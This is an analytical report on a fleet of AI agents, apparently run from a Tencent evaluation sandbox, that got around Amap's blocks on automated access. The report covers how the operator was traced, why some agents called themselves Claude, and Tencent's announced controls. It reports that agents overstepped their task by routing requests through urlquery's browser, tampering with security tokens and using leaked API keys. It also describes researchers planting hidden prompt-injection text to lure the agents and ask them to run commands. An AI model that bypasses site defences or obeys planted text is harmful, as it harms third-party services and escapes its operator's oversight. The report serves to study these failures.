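How much the date labels narrow down the location depends on when the agents wrote them. A label written at 23:00 UTC with the next day's date fits any clock at least one hour ahead of UTC, which includes much of Europe. One written at 16:30 UTC with the next day's date fits only clocks at least seven and a half hours ahead. The researchers would need labels from just before and just after 16:00 UTC to identify China's time zone, which Singapore, Taiwan and Western Australia share. The full report concludes only that the dates suggest an East Asian time zone, which is more accurate than specifying China's.

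An agent usually takes the date from its computer's clock or from its instructions, so a European customer with a server set to Hong Kong time could have produced the same labels. The dates are consistent with a Chinese operator, but they add little to the evidence from the inboxes.

| Trace | What it supports | What an ordinary customer's activity would have looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Inboxes created from Tencent Cloud | The code ran on Tencent's cloud | The same |
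| Proxy named "hysandbox-ats" | The code ran behind a proxy with that name | No proxy name, or one that the customer had chosen |
| Certificate for a hysandbox domain | Tencent had something of its own called hysandbox | At most a certificate for the customer's own domain |
| "hy" in both names | Some connection with Hunyuan | No reason to use these letters |
| Next day's date in late labels | A clock or calendar set to East Asian time | Dependent on the customer's settings |

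None of these traces identifies the people who started the runs. Outsiders would need something like an account name, an internal project name or the operator's own logs to identify them.

### From "likely" to "consistent with"

The preliminary report described the fleet as "likely from Tencent Hy", which could refer to the people running the agents, the model inside them, or both. The full report, published ten days later, described the sandbox as "consistent with" Hunyuan's infrastructure.

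The full report makes a weaker claim, and makes it about the sandbox rather than the whole fleet. Calling Hunyuan the likely source means that it was more probable than the alternatives, whereas "consistent with" means only that the evidence does not contradict the idea.

The researchers probably changed their wording because a person close to Tencent attributed the activity to an evaluation team separate from Hunyuan. The infrastructure evidence had not weakened in those ten days, and the researchers had found more matching inboxes.

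Press reports differed in how firmly they linked the agents to Tencent. *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* (Downing, 2026), a Tom's Hardware story, uses "likely" in its headline, but its summary says that the proxy's name pointed to Hunyuan's models. The name could at most identify who had set up the sandbox, and a sandbox can run any company's model. FintecDaily was more cautious, writing on 15 October that the available evidence could not confirm that Tencent operated the agents. The traces could not confirm it, although the certificate had already made it less likely that an outside customer was running them.

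In its statement the next day, Tencent acknowledged the agents but said the activity had not come from Hunyuan. If this is right, the researchers identified the company correctly but probably not the unit. They had inferred the unit from two letters in a name and from a resemblance between the agents' code and that of several models, including Hunyuan's.

### Why the task looks like a test

The programs from which the researchers worked out the agents' questions also give some idea of what the questions were for.

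Data collection doesn't explain the runs well, because each one looked up a single place. The records cover 216 places, while Amap has information on more than 80 million. Some programs also accepted month-old copies of a page, which would be odd for a company building a map product but makes sense if the answer only has to match one on file. A trial for a larger collection might have been just as small, but its operator would more likely have written one program and used it for every place.

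The operator also made no visible effort to hide. A company secretly copying a rival's data would be unlikely to send its requests through a proxy that carried its own abbreviation. After the preliminary report named Tencent, the agents kept creating inboxes from the same cloud.

The agents were probably not answering questions from real users of an assistant, though it's possible. They looked up more than 200 places in a single day, nearly always for the same obscure statistic. Real users would also ask about opening hours, tickets and parking.

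A test is a much better explanation, because a question about an entrance share is easy to grade and hard to answer from memory. The examiner could look up each figure on Amap's public page beforehand.

However, the same features would also fit training. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model many questions with checkable answers and adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more common. This adjustment happens on the developer's own computers, so a training run and a test can look alike from outside. At most 14 runs were visible at once, which is some evidence for a test, because training usually takes a great many attempts. But that figure excludes any runs that never used urlquery.

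钛媒体's second article points out that if a developer rewards an agent during training for an answer it got through a workaround, the model may learn to use workarounds elsewhere. A test doesn't change the model. Tencent called the work an evaluation, and outsiders have to rely on its word for that.

The second article also argues that if the models came from other companies, Tencent must really have been testing how well its own sandbox held agents facing a website with defences. This doesn't follow, because AI developers routinely test competitors' models to compare them with their own. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, the model card (a document describing a model and its test results) for an early version of Hy4, reports a comparison with two models from other Chinese developers, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, in which 163 of the company's experts rated the answers without knowing which model had written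 them. A couple of hundred questions with exact numerical answers would also be of little use for testing a sandbox.

### Hy-LifeSearch

The Hy4 card may contain a clue to which test the agents were taking. 钛媒体 reports that the card, which Tencent released in late August, lists an internal search benchmark (a fixed set of questions for comparing models) called Hy-LifeSearch, and that the Swarmchasers suspect a connection. The name suits the task, since people look up things like the busiest entrance to a zoo in daily life. Tencent has not published the questions, so outsiders can't check whether any of them concern Amap.

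*LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark that Tencent's LLM Department published in October, has almost the same name and may be a public version. Its 203 tasks, in Chinese and English, are based on real users' queries about everyday life and work. The department used it to compare 12 research agents under the same conditions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, at 63.4%. So at least one group at Tencent was evaluating other companies' models on broadly similar searches at about the time of the incident.

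The agents' tasks are a poor match for the published benchmark. *LifeSearch* is meant for open-ended questions that require an agent to search at length and combine what it finds, whereas an entrance share is a single number. The Amap questions alone also seem to outnumber all the tasks in the benchmark, since the scan records include 216 places. Hy-LifeSearch could be a larger internal collection that includes short factual questions, or the agents could have been taking a different test.

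Even a confirmed link to Hy-LifeSearch would not show which team ran the agents. Hunyuan used the benchmark for its own model card, but an evaluation group elsewhere in Tencent could have run the same questions on other companies' models.

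## Why some agents called themselves Claude

The network traces show where the agents' code ran, but not which model wrote it. The labels on some agents' scans contained the word "claude", which suggested that the model was Claude, made by the American company Anthropic. The Swarmchasers concluded early on, for fairly good reasons, that the labels were wrong. Their evidence about which model the agents actually used is much weaker.

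### How many labels

Perez and colleagues counted 211 scan reports with a "claude" label, 202 of them from 4 October. The first appeared at 23:36 UTC on 30 September, the evening the agents began submitting their own programs.

The 211 reports are about 10% of the 2,048 scans up to 4 October. 钛媒体's second article gives about 19%, but this is a share of the labels, and many scans had no label. If both figures cover the same period and each labelled scan had one label, about 1,100 scans, a little over half, had a label. The 19% could also come from a later count or from counting each distinct label once.

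Neither percentage is the share of agents that called themselves Claude. One run could submit dozens of programs with the same label, so the 202 labels on 4 October may come from far fewer runs. An agent that copied a program from urlquery's public record could also have copied its label.

### Comparing the code with known models

Language models tend to write code in different styles. One may comment on every step, while another uses short variable names. The Swarmchasers compared the style of the agents' code and labels with samples from known models. The closest matches were Hy4, from Tencent, and GLM, a family of models from the Chinese developer Zhipu, while Claude was not a good match.

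The preliminary report called the fleet "almost certainly not Claude". Ten days later, Eicher and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the agents identifying as Claude were "likely mistaken". The later wording is easier to defend because this kind of comparison has several weaknesses.

The comparison can only show the best match among the models it includes. By the time the preliminary report came out, the inboxes had already pointed to Tencent, so Hy4 was an obvious model to try. A model from a less obvious developer might have matched better, but the comparison would have missed it if nobody sampled it.

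The number of samples matters too. A few programs from each model may be enough to show that one of them writes very differently from the fleet, but telling two similar models apart takes many more. The fleet's 426 decoded programs also amount to a smaller sample than that number suggests, because some were near-copies of others and add little new evidence of how the model writes.

Instructions can also change a model's style. If all the agents were given instructions that included the same sample program, quite different models might have imitated it. A fair test would give each candidate model the same questions, instructions and tools as the agents, but outsiders have seen neither the questions nor the instructions.

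A model's name may also affect its style. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* describes an experiment that assigned seven Chinese and Western models the identities of other models. When told it was Claude, GLM picked up some of Claude's stylistic habits and censored its answers less. Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did not change its style or behaviour. The experiment did not cover short programs for reading map pages, but it suggests researchers should sample GLM both under its own name and as "Claude" before comparing it with the fleet.

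Because of these weaknesses, the comparison is better evidence that the fleet wasn't running on Claude than that it was running on Hy4. Hy4 and GLM come from different companies, so any features the fleet shared with both can't single out one developer.

Other researchers could repeat at least the Hy4 part of the test. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, describes Hy4 Preview as an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model and run it. The download is 1.56 terabytes, so an ordinary computer would not be enough.

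The Swarmchasers also looked at when Claude itself writes its name in a label. Eicher and colleagues found that it does so once it has said its name in the conversation. A real Claude agent could therefore produce a "claude" label, so the researchers could not dismiss the labels as uncharacteristic of Claude. If other models behave the same way, the label appears because the model stated or accepted earlier in the run that it was Claude.

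### How often models get their own names wrong

A model cannot directly look up which model it is. It generates a name like any other text, from patterns learned in training and the text in its context. Developers train their models to give the right name, but this does not always work.

*Who do LLMs self-identify as* (2026) is the largest recent test. It put eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", to 190 models in eight languages, five times each, for a total of 320 answers per model. The models were given no instructions about who they were. About 60% of them gave a wrong name at least once, and about 8% of all answers named the wrong model. But the median model was wrong less than 1% of the time, so a minority of models made most of the errors.

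Most of the wrong answers were ChatGPT or Claude. When Kimi K2 and two of its later versions gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time. Other models gave wrong names almost at random. Perceptron Mk1 was wrong in 88% of its answers, and its wrong answers named more than a dozen different models.

In an earlier test, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, 38 of 102 models claimed to be another model at least once without any prompting. The rate was 77% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale and 39% for Kimi K2.5. Several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, made the mistake only when asked in Chinese.

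Claude's own errors in Chinese matter here because the fleet's questions were about Chinese places. In ZenMux's *Data Explorer*, a set of test results from a company that sells access to many models, Claude Opus 4.8 named itself correctly in every English answer but in only 67.3% of those in Simplified Chinese. Its most common mistake was to call itself DeepSeek. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no mistakes in Chinese but some in French, German and Russian, almost the reverse of the earlier finding. The rates evidently depend a good deal on the exact questions and how the tester runs the model. The newer Claude 5.5 models always gave the right name.

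None of these tests measured how often an agent writes the wrong name in a label while working on something else, so the 8% of wrong answers shouldn't be compared with the 10% of scans labelled "claude". The tests do show that a model's claim to be Claude is weak evidence that it is, particularly if the model is Chinese.

Deception is an unlikely explanation, although FintecDaily writes that the agents actively lied about their identity and calls this strategic disguise. To lie, a model must have some idea that the name it gives is false. *Some models don't identify with their official name* reports how models responded when challenged about their claims. Kimi K2.5, which had called itself Claude, was sceptical of the correction in one run. In another, it accepted that it might be wrong because it could not inspect its own code or weights. Qwen3.5 Plus, which had claimed to come from Google,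 corrected itself at once. These look like the answers of models that don't reliably know their own names. The name Claude would also have been a poor disguise for the fleet, since its requests carried the name of Tencent's sandbox.

### Where the name could have come from

The simplest explanation is that the agents picked up the name from ordinary training text. Models learn from web text that includes many conversations with AI assistants, and these conversations often mention the assistant's name. According to *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, in the period after ChatGPT came out, almost every assistant said OpenAI had made it, because the AI assistant in the training data was usually ChatGPT. As text from other assistants spread, the mistakes became more varied and started to depend on the context. An agent that writes code and uses tools may resemble the Claude in its training data more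 than any other assistant.

A model can also pick up the name through *distillation*, in which a developer deliberately trains it on the outputs of a stronger model. It may then learn the stronger model's name along with its abilities. Caixin Global's *OpenClaw Craze Fuels Fresh AI Ambitions, Fears in China* (2026) reports that in February Anthropic accused companies including DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI of using Claude to generate more than 16 million outputs for training their own models. The companies Caixin names do not include Tencent or Zhipu. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* mentions reports of both GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 calling themselves Claude, but treats distillation as only one possible cause, along with Claude's text getting into the training data by accident.

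The wrong name doesn't show which of these happened. A model that consistently calls itself Claude, as Kimi does, is more likely to have been distilled from Claude than one that gives a different name each time. But Claude sometimes calls itself Qwen or DeepSeek, and few people would conclude that Anthropic had distilled those models. There is no evidence that distillation explains the labels on the Amap scans.

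The name may also have come from the agents' instructions. A *system prompt* is text that an operator puts before the conversation, often to tell the model its name and role, and users may never see it. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* tried to exclude hidden prompts by sending a very short message and checking whether the service charged for more text than the message contained. Of 238 models available through one marketplace, only 180 had at least one provider that added nothing. The added text may not have included a name, but it was common enough to distort a test that ignored it.

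According to 钛媒体's second article, the Swarmchasers considered a version of this explanation in which the software running the agents contained a line such as "you are Claude Code". Claude Code is Anthropic's program for running a model as a coding agent, and it also works with other companies' models. DeepSeek, for example, optimised its V4 models for it, according to The New Claw Times (2026). An evaluation team could have run several models in the same software to compare them fairly and left the software's standard instructions in place. Some agents later told the researchers that they were running in Claude Code, but they could have been repeating those instructions or guessing.

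Under this explanation, the agents could all have had the same instruction and still left "claude" out of most of their labels. A label needs only to be recognisable, and Claude itself adds its name only after it has mentioned it. I find this explanation at least as plausible as any based on the model's training, and outsiders could easily check it if Tencent published the instructions.

### Hy4 and Tencent's "third-party models"

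Tencent said the activity involved third-party models and did not come from Hunyuan, which seems to conflict with the match to Hy4. But the statement is ambiguous, because "Hunyuan" could mean either the unit or its models. The Swarmchasers' source close to Tencent was more specific, saying that the agents under test were not built on Hunyuan's models, 观察者网 reports. A person familiar with the matter confirmed this account to 岳, but may have been the same source.

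Several possibilities would fit at least part of the evidence:

| What ran | Fit with the code comparison | Fit with Tencent's account |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | Good, if Hy4 simply has similar habits | Good |
| Several outside models, including GLM | Good, if GLM wrote most of the programs | Good |
| Outside models, with Hy4 for comparison | Good, and explains both matches | Incomplete at best; contradicts the source |
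| An outside model built on Hy4 | Explains the match with Hy4 better than the one with GLM | Third-party in a narrow sense; contradicts the source |
| A model missing from the comparison | Possible, if it writes like Hy4 and GLM | Good |
| Claude | Poor | Good, since Claude is a third-party model to Tencent |

The first two are the most plausible. GLM is another company's model, its code resembles the fleet's, and users have reported an earlier version calling itself Claude. Tencent also had an obvious reason to test GLM, since it had already compared Hy4 with GLM 5.3 in the Hy4 model card. But all of this evidence is circumstantial, and nothing published shows that GLM ran in Tencent's sandbox.

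If the agents used a mixture of models, that would help explain why only some labels contained the name, since one model might have called itself Claude while the others did not. A mixture would also make Claude harder to rule out completely, because a comparison based mostly on another model's programs could miss a few real Claude runs. Ruling those out would require showing that the programs labelled "claude" do not match Claude either.

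The third possibility is more plausible than Tencent's account suggests, because companies usually test competitors' models to compare them with their own. But Hy4 could have answered the questions in a separate test or on another day.

Another developer is unlikely to have built the model from Hy4, even though the open weights would allow it. That developer would have had only about a month after Hy4 Preview's release to adapt it and get the result into Tencent's evaluation.

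Tencent could settle the matter by checking its logs, which should show which model handled each run. The models' developers would also have records if Tencent used their paid services, but there may be no outside record if it ran open-weight models on its own servers.

Outsiders could still narrow down the possibilities by sorting the labels by run. If some runs always used "claude" and others never did, that would point to different models or different instructions. If the name appeared only some of the time within single runs, it would be more likely that one model used the name inconsistently. Outsiders could also check whether the style comparison correctly identifies programs from models whose identity is already known. If it often confused GLM with Hy4, the apparent conflict with Tencent's account would largely disappear.

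## What the agents said when researchers wrote to them

The fleet kept running for four days after the preliminary report came out, and at least some of the agents seem to have read it. This gave the Swarmchasers a chance to ask the agents directly who they were and what they were doing. About ten requests reached them, but they learned little new about the operator.

### The note and the pause

The first outsider known to have written to the fleet was the third party who left the note on 5 October, 38 minutes before the scans paused for almost eight hours. The operator may have read the warning, stopped the agents and then resumed despite the warning, but the timing alone does not establish this.

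But the agents had paused for longer than that before anyone wrote about it. Perez and colleagues counted no Amap submissions in the first 18 hours of 29 September, and their timeline shows none on 2 October. The note arrived shortly before noon Chinese time during the National Day holiday, when few people would have been checking an inbox that the agents had created for themselves. The scans resumed at 20:00 Chinese time. Restarting exactly on the hour could mean that the runs followed a schedule, though a single restart is weak evidence.

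Perez and colleagues also point out that the fleet created a new inbox only at 15:47, once the old one had reached its cap, rather than in response to the note. So nobody seems to have followed the third party's advice, but someone may have read the note and decided that the test was harmless enough to continue.

It is also unclear whether the publicity ended the activity on 8 October. FintecDaily writes that the project stopped after the incident became public, while 观察者网 reports only that it has ended. The activity may have ended because the test had no questions left.

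### How the researchers made contact

Two days after publishing the preliminary report, the researchers found the word "fleet", their own name for the agents, in a code comment in one of the inboxes, according to 钛媒体. This was only a hint that the agents had read the report, because the researchers could not be sure who had written the comment and programmers often call any group of machines a fleet.

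The agents could have found the report in at least two ways. The third party's note cited it, so an agent that opened the inbox to collect a result would have seen the reference. An agent searching the web for a park's entrance figures could also have come across the report, which names several of the places.

The researchers then added text to the report's web page that was hidden from human readers but visible to programs fetching the page. It advertised a free service in which an AI that could operate a computer would look up Amap data. The researchers actually ran the service themselves, with help from a Claude agent. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 (2026) reported in *论人情世故，腾讯这批闯祸的Agent上大分了* that the first request came on 7 October and that ten messages had arrived by the next morning. The agents asked about places including Chengdu Zoo and World Park.

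These requests are much better evidence of agents reading the page than the comment is, because the offer was in the hidden text. They do not prove that every sender belonged to the fleet. A curious person could have found the text in the page's code and written in, or an AI assistant summarising the report for someone could have taken up the offer. One agent's request is more convincing because it concerned the number of entrance labels at a tourist site. Someone imitating the fleet would more likely have asked for an entrance share, because that is how the preliminary report describes the task.

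岳 lists asking the researchers for help as one of the agents' workarounds, but doesn't mention that the researchers had planted the offer to help. The agents could still have ignored the offer. By accepting it, they told a stranger about their work and relied on whatever data the stranger sent back.

Security researchers call this kind of hidden text a *prompt injection*, which is text someone plants where a model will read it, to influence what the model does. Antipov treats the episode as a demonstration of the risk. A malicious person could have made the same offer and returned false figures or harmful instructions.

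### The exchange of 7 October

Eicher and colleagues published parts of one conversation, which took place in Chinese. At 22:21 UTC the researchers asked the agent which model it was and whether it was communicating with other agents, and if so where. The agent replied less than seven minutes later, but answered neither question in the published part of its reply. It called itself an automated research agent and said its operator was checking a public fact, the number of entrance labels for a tourist site on Amap, which involved nothing sensitive.

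The researchers took 82 minutes to write back. They supplied the three pieces of information the agent had wanted to verify, then asked about the computer it was running on. They suggested commands that would show its operating system and running programs, and told it to leave out passwords, keys and other secrets.

The agent again answered within seven minutes. It said the results matched its own and that its task was complete. It also said it was in a restricted Tencent sandbox with no direct internet connection. It declined to give details of its processes, routes or network configuration, citing security, and thanked the researchers again for their help.

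The refusal was sensible, because a stranger could use those details to look for weaknesses in the sandbox. The agent had been less discreet earlier, when it named Tencent. An operator might have wanted to keep that private, although the preliminary report had already published the name.

The agent said the figures matched, but the researchers had already sent their answer, so it could have agreed without finding the number itself. Checking this would require the agent's logs.

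If both replies came from one run, that run lasted more than an hour and a half and spent most of that time waiting. FintecDaily reported that another agent asked about Mochou Lake Park, waited 45 minutes without a reply and then got the data from a cached copy. These runs evidently had long time limits, and nobody seems to have stepped in while they waited for a stranger to answer.

### What the other agents said

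The other answers varied. Some agents called themselves Claude, and some said they were running in Claude Code. Some said they were taking a benchmark or another evaluation, and others said they were answering a user's question. One wrote that it was "a single session", not the fleet the researchers were investigating. The table compares the agents' main statements with the other evidence.

| What agents said | Comparison with other evidence |
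|---|---|
| They were in a restricted sandbox behind a proxy | Matches the network traces, which the preliminary report had already described |
| They were Claude | Conflicts with the comparison of their code |
| They were in an evaluation | Matches Tencent's later statement |
| They were answering a user's question | Conflicts with Tencent's later statement |
| They were single sessions, not part of a fleet | Compatible with the lack of any sign of coordination |
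| They did not touch sensitive data | Possibly true of those agents, but other runs used a leaked key or tried test servers |

All the agents said they were in a sandbox, according to 字母榜. An agent could work this out from its blocked connections, so this answer deserves more trust than a claim about which model it was.

The agents disagreed about whether this was an evaluation, which suggests that their instructions did not include this information. An agent told that it was taking a test would presumably have said so, unless it was also told to keep this secret. Those that answered correctly may have guessed, since a question about the percentage of visitors using one gate of a zoo looks like something from a benchmark.

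The agents denied that they belonged to a fleet. Each agent worked on one question and, as far as anyone has found, had no contact with the others, so "a single session" was an accurate description given what it knew. Its only evidence that many similar runs were in progress was the report, and a model has little basis for deciding whether such a report is about itself. FintecDaily nevertheless treats the denials as strategic disguise.

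The statements about sensitive data may have come from the agents' instructions. The Swarmchasers suspected this and asked Tencent whether the system prompt had a rule about using only public data. If it did, the run that used a leaked key may have broken an explicit rule, although a model could have reasoned that a key posted on the public web was public data. If it didn't, the agents may have been trying to reassure someone who had just accused them of misbehaving. Nearly identical wording in different agents' full messages would point to shared instructions, although the similarity could also come from the page they had all read.

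The researchers also found that agents said more when addressed in Chinese and offered help. This seems plausible for agents working on Chinese questions, but with only about ten requests, the difference could easily be due to chance. The offer of help also gave the agents a reason to say whatever would get them the data. The agents that wrote in were not typical of the fleet, since they had all found the report and accepted an offer from an unknown service.

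The agents' politeness attracted a lot of attention. According to 字母榜, the researchers found it touching and did not know what to make of it. The simplest explanation is that developers train models to be polite to the people they write to. An agent that thanks someone for data may just be following that training, so its thanks are weak evidence of how it would behave when a website refuses it access.

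### The claim to be first

Eicher and colleagues write that, as far as they know, this was the first time an outside party had communicated with a running rogue agent fleet. The claim is plausible if read with all its qualifiers. FintecDaily's version, that humans had never before had two-way communication with AI agents running unsupervised on the public internet, is broader and much harder to defend.

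Agents had been contacting strangers for weeks. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Schneier (2026) published two emails he had received from senders that appeared to be agents. One sender introduced itself as an autonomous Claude instance that had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 and had set up its own mail server. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes an agent that wrote to him on 8 September to offer marketing advice. Its platform allows agents to contact people, subject to permissions. Anyone who replied to such an email while the agent was still active could have had a conversation with it.

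These agents were not known to belong to a rogue fleet, and they made contact first, apparently as part of their work. The Swarmchasers reached agents whose operator had not invited outside contact. The third party had written to the fleet two days earlier, but nobody is known to have replied.

Earlier searches for rogue agents had mostly relied on the traces they left. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a Discord chat server, called Swarmchasers by September, whose members said they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. One member had his own AI agent search for the odd names and repeated phrases that agents used. Someone may have exchanged messages with a rogue agent on one of those sites without realising it, so the claim to be first is hard to check.

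### Questioning someone else's agents

The researchers deceived the agents about who was offering the service and why. Antipov reports that the researchers later admitted the deception and closed access. Eicher and colleagues also published the questions they asked and a section on what to consider before contacting such agents.

The deception did little visible harm. In the printed exchange, the researchers gave the agent the information it wanted and told it not to send secrets. But they also interfered with the test. If Tencent recorded a correct answer for that run, the answer may have come partly from the researchers, and Tencent would not have known this from the answer alone.

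Asking an agent to run commands is harder to justify. The commands themselves were harmless, but they would have run on a computer the researchers had no permission to use. Companies that hire people to test their security normally agree in advance what the testers may do. Most companies would treat it as an attempted intrusion if someone posed as a helpful service and persuaded an employee to run the same commands. Most of the agents refused, but the researchers could not have known that they would.

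The best argument for contacting the agents is that they were active on other companies' services and nobody had publicly taken responsibility for them. If an agent had named its operator or described its instructions, that could have helped stop the activity. But a model's statements about itself are unreliable, and these agents had read a report naming the likely operator, so even a frank answer would have needed checking against other evidence. A few questions about the task would have been enough to learn what the agents could usefully tell outsiders.

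In *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) took a more cautious approach to agents, reportedly OpenAI's, that had targeted the Australian government and other organisations. Their team at the security firm Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours on the case and used only public data. The drawback was that, with some records erased or inaccessible, they could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data. Questioning the agents would probably not have filled this gap, since the Amap agents disclosed little technical information.

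Kgomo asks who would take responsibility for the exchange if he replied to the email he received. There was no settled convention for this, and responsibility was even less clear in the Amap conversations. Tencent's agents disclosed information that Tencent may not have wanted to share, in response to a service that misrepresented itself and partly in conversation with another AI agent.

According to 钛媒体, the researchers also acknowledged that they had not told Tencent before publishing the preliminary report. Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the affected company privately and give it time to respond. There were reasons to move faster in this case, since the activity was still going on, some of the records would expire, and an operator with advance warning could have deleted evidence.

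The researchers could have saved the public records first and then alerted Tencent. By the time they published, they had traced the inboxes to Tencent Cloud. Tencent could have investigated the account if a customer was running the agents, or stopped the test if it was running them itself. According to 观察者网, the researchers did send Tencent questions before publishing the full report, but had received no formal reply when it came out on 14 October.

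The preliminary report was published while the agents were still running, which also makes their later successes and repeated methods harder to interpret. The report described methods the agents had used, and its update of 5 October, later extended, gave entrance shares for World Park, one of the places agents asked about. An agent could therefore have found its answer, or a way to get it, in the report.

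## Tencent's account and the controls it announced

Tencent issued its statement on 16 October, twelve days after the preliminary report named the company. According to The Straits Times, this was apparently the first time a major Chinese company had acknowledged rogue actions by AI agents. Hunyuan's post on X is so short that single words matter, and news outlets reported some of them differently.

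### What Tencent wrote

钛媒体's second article prints the fullest text, in Chinese. It contains these points:

- The activity came from an evaluation of third-party models and not from Tencent Hunyuan.
- During the evaluation, some agents browsed the web in ways Tencent had not intended.
- Tencent's review found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination.
- Tencent takes the findings very seriously.
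- It is strengthening its network access controls and its monitoring of agents.

Amir (2026), in *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior*, a TechRadar story, quotes Tencent's English wording about the browsing in the headline.

*智能体试图绕过限制访问高德地图信息？腾讯回应* (韦, 2026), a story in The Beijing News (新京报), quotes Hunyuan as saying that the activity came from an evaluation of third-party models, "not Tencent Cloud". That would contradict the best evidence in the case, since the agents created their inboxes from Tencent Cloud addresses. The wording is almost certainly a slip, because the text in 钛媒体 has "Tencent Hunyuan" at that point and The Straits Times also reports a denial about Hunyuan.

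*腾讯云声明* (凤凰网科技, 2026) makes a different mistake by naming Tencent Cloud as the author of the statement. Like the others, it reports that the denial was about Hunyuan. But the mistake might lead readers to expect the new controls to apply to every customer, which nothing in the text supports.

The outlets that agree on Hunyuan interpret the ambiguous name differently. The Straits Times reports that the activity did not originate from Hunyuan's *models*, while 凤凰网科技 writes that the models did not come from the Hunyuan *team*. Under either version, Hunyuan could have built the sandbox and another team could have used it. That would explain why the sandbox's name pointed to Hunyuan and why Hunyuan could promise to tighten controls on agents it says were not its own.

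Reports also differ on how Tencent worded its denial about targeting. 钛媒体 says it denied a deliberate targeted attack, while The Straits Times and 韦's story say it denied "deliberate targeting". The latter is a broader denial, because a company can single out a website without attacking it. The broader wording is probably closer to the original, since two separate accounts have it.

### What a person close to Tencent had already said

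Most of this was public before Tencent posted anything. According to 观察者网, the person close to Tencent who attributed the agents to a separate evaluation team had direct knowledge of the matter. This person told the Swarmchasers that the work was a temporary research project to test how well third-party models browse the web and answer questions, and that it had ended. An internal review had found no sign that the agents had coordinated against a particular platform or broken into outside systems.

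The official statement repeats the main points, but Tencent did not say publicly that the project was temporary or had ended, or which team was responsible. It also did not repeat the claim that the agents had not broken into anything. Only the official statement acknowledges unintended behaviour and announces new controls.

This official acknowledgement is less relaxed than a comment that 岳 had published a day earlier. The person who saw nothing abnormal in the agents' behaviour had added that the agents were just looking for every possible way to complete the task. Both descriptions could be true, because trying every possible way is fairly normal for an agent, and the people running the test may still not have wanted it. The difference matters because a company that considers the behaviour normal has less reason to change its systems.

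The anonymous account is more detailed than the statement, but holding Tencent to it is harder. If the project turned out to have continued after 8 October, for example, Tencent could point out that it had never said the project stopped then.

The statement also left unanswered at least one important question the researchers had sent Tencent: whether the agents had been instructed to use only public data.

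Alibaba's refusal to comment is weak evidence of how seriously it took the incident, since a company has an obvious reason not to discuss which of its test servers respond to requests from outside. But without Alibaba's account, the claim about outside systems remains largely untested.

### Which claims have outside support

| Claim | Made by | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agents were part of an evaluation | Tencent | Good but indirect: the questions suit a test, though they would also suit training |
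| The models were third-party | Tencent | Weak: the code resembled both GLM and Tencent's own Hy4 |
| Hunyuan did not run the agents | Tencent | None; the sandbox's name suggests some connection |
| The browsing was unintended | Tencent | Some: the operator made no visible effort to hide |
| No deliberate targeting | Tencent | Mixed: no sign of bulk copying, but the questions needed Amap |
| No coordination | Tencent | Good: the researchers found no shared channel and no simultaneous change of method |
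| The project has ended | Person close to Tencent | Some: the last recorded activity was on 8 October |
| No break-in to outside systems | Person close to Tencent | Some: the researchers found none, but could not see Alibaba's logs |
| Controls are being strengthened | Tencent | None |

Tencent's denial that it targeted Amap depends heavily on what "targeting" means. Tencent had no apparent plan to attack Amap or copy its database, but most of the questions seem to have needed figures that only Amap has. A person who wrote those questions would have chosen Amap deliberately, even if only because its figures were convenient, but if a program generated them from real users' searches, perhaps nobody chose Amap. Tencent hasn't said how it made the questions, so the denial can't be checked.

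Something similar applies to "unintended". The people who designed the test may not have known that Amap blocks programs. Or they may have expected agents to get the figures through a web reader, which many browsing agents use routinely, but not to go further. In either case, the use of leaked keys could have surprised them. But "web-browsing behavior" understates this, because using another company's credentials goes well beyond browsing.

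Tencent's review probably had a blind spot too, because its proxy could record what an agent submitted to urlquery but not the requests that urlquery's browser then sent to Amap. To find out what had happened, its staff would have had to decode the submitted programs and look up the public scan reports, as the Swarmchasers did. Tencent hasn't described how it did the review, so its finding of "no evidence" could rest on a thorough search or a quick look at the proxy's logs.

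### What the two measures usually involve

Tencent has published no details of either measure. What follows is a general explanation of such controls, and Tencent's own may differ.

*Network access control* limits which sites and services a sandbox can reach. An operator can block known problem sites and allow everything else, or allow approved sites and block everything else. A list of blocked sites is more convenient but always incomplete. On 5 October, for example, the fleet's agents began using several public services they had not used before. A list of approved sites blocks any new service until someone approves it.

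An operator can also restrict what a program may do on a site, for example by letting it read pages but not submit forms. This would have been of limited help here, because an agent needed only a simple page request to use urlquery's browser, as 钛媒体's second article points out. The proxy may classify such a request as reading.

*Agent monitoring* means recording what the agents do, raising an alert when something looks unusual, and being able to stop a run. The record can cover outbound traffic, the tools the agent uses and the text the model writes as it works. Traffic is the easiest to check automatically. The model's text may explain why it did something, but such explanations aren't always accurate.

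Tencent already had a place to do both, the proxy that carried the sandbox's outbound traffic. Whether the proxy kept logs is unknown. Tencent's statement that it is "strengthening" its controls suggests that some already existed, but they might have been as basic as a block on direct connections.

### What would have caught each kind of behaviour

The table below applies three possible controls to what the agents did: an allowlist, a traffic alert and clearer instructions. It assumes that the allowlist permits a search engine and the public pages the questions require, including Amap's. The alert responds to heavy traffic to one outside service. Under the instructions, the agent must use only public pages and credentials supplied by the operator, and must report a refusal as its result. Tencent did not include clearer instructions in the measures it announced.

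| Behaviour | List of permitted sites | Traffic alert | Clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running programs in urlquery's browser | Would block it | Would catch it | Might prevent it |
| Reading Amap through web readers and translation services | Would block it, unless the list included those services | Would probably miss direct use, which looks like ordinary browsing | Might prevent it, if they mentioned such services |
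| Tampering with security tokens | Would block attempts through urlquery; direct attempts on Amap could continue | Would see only the traffic to urlquery | Would probably prevent most of it |
| Using leaked API keys | Would block it, unless the list covered Amap's data service | Would see only the traffic to urlquery | Would forbid it clearly |
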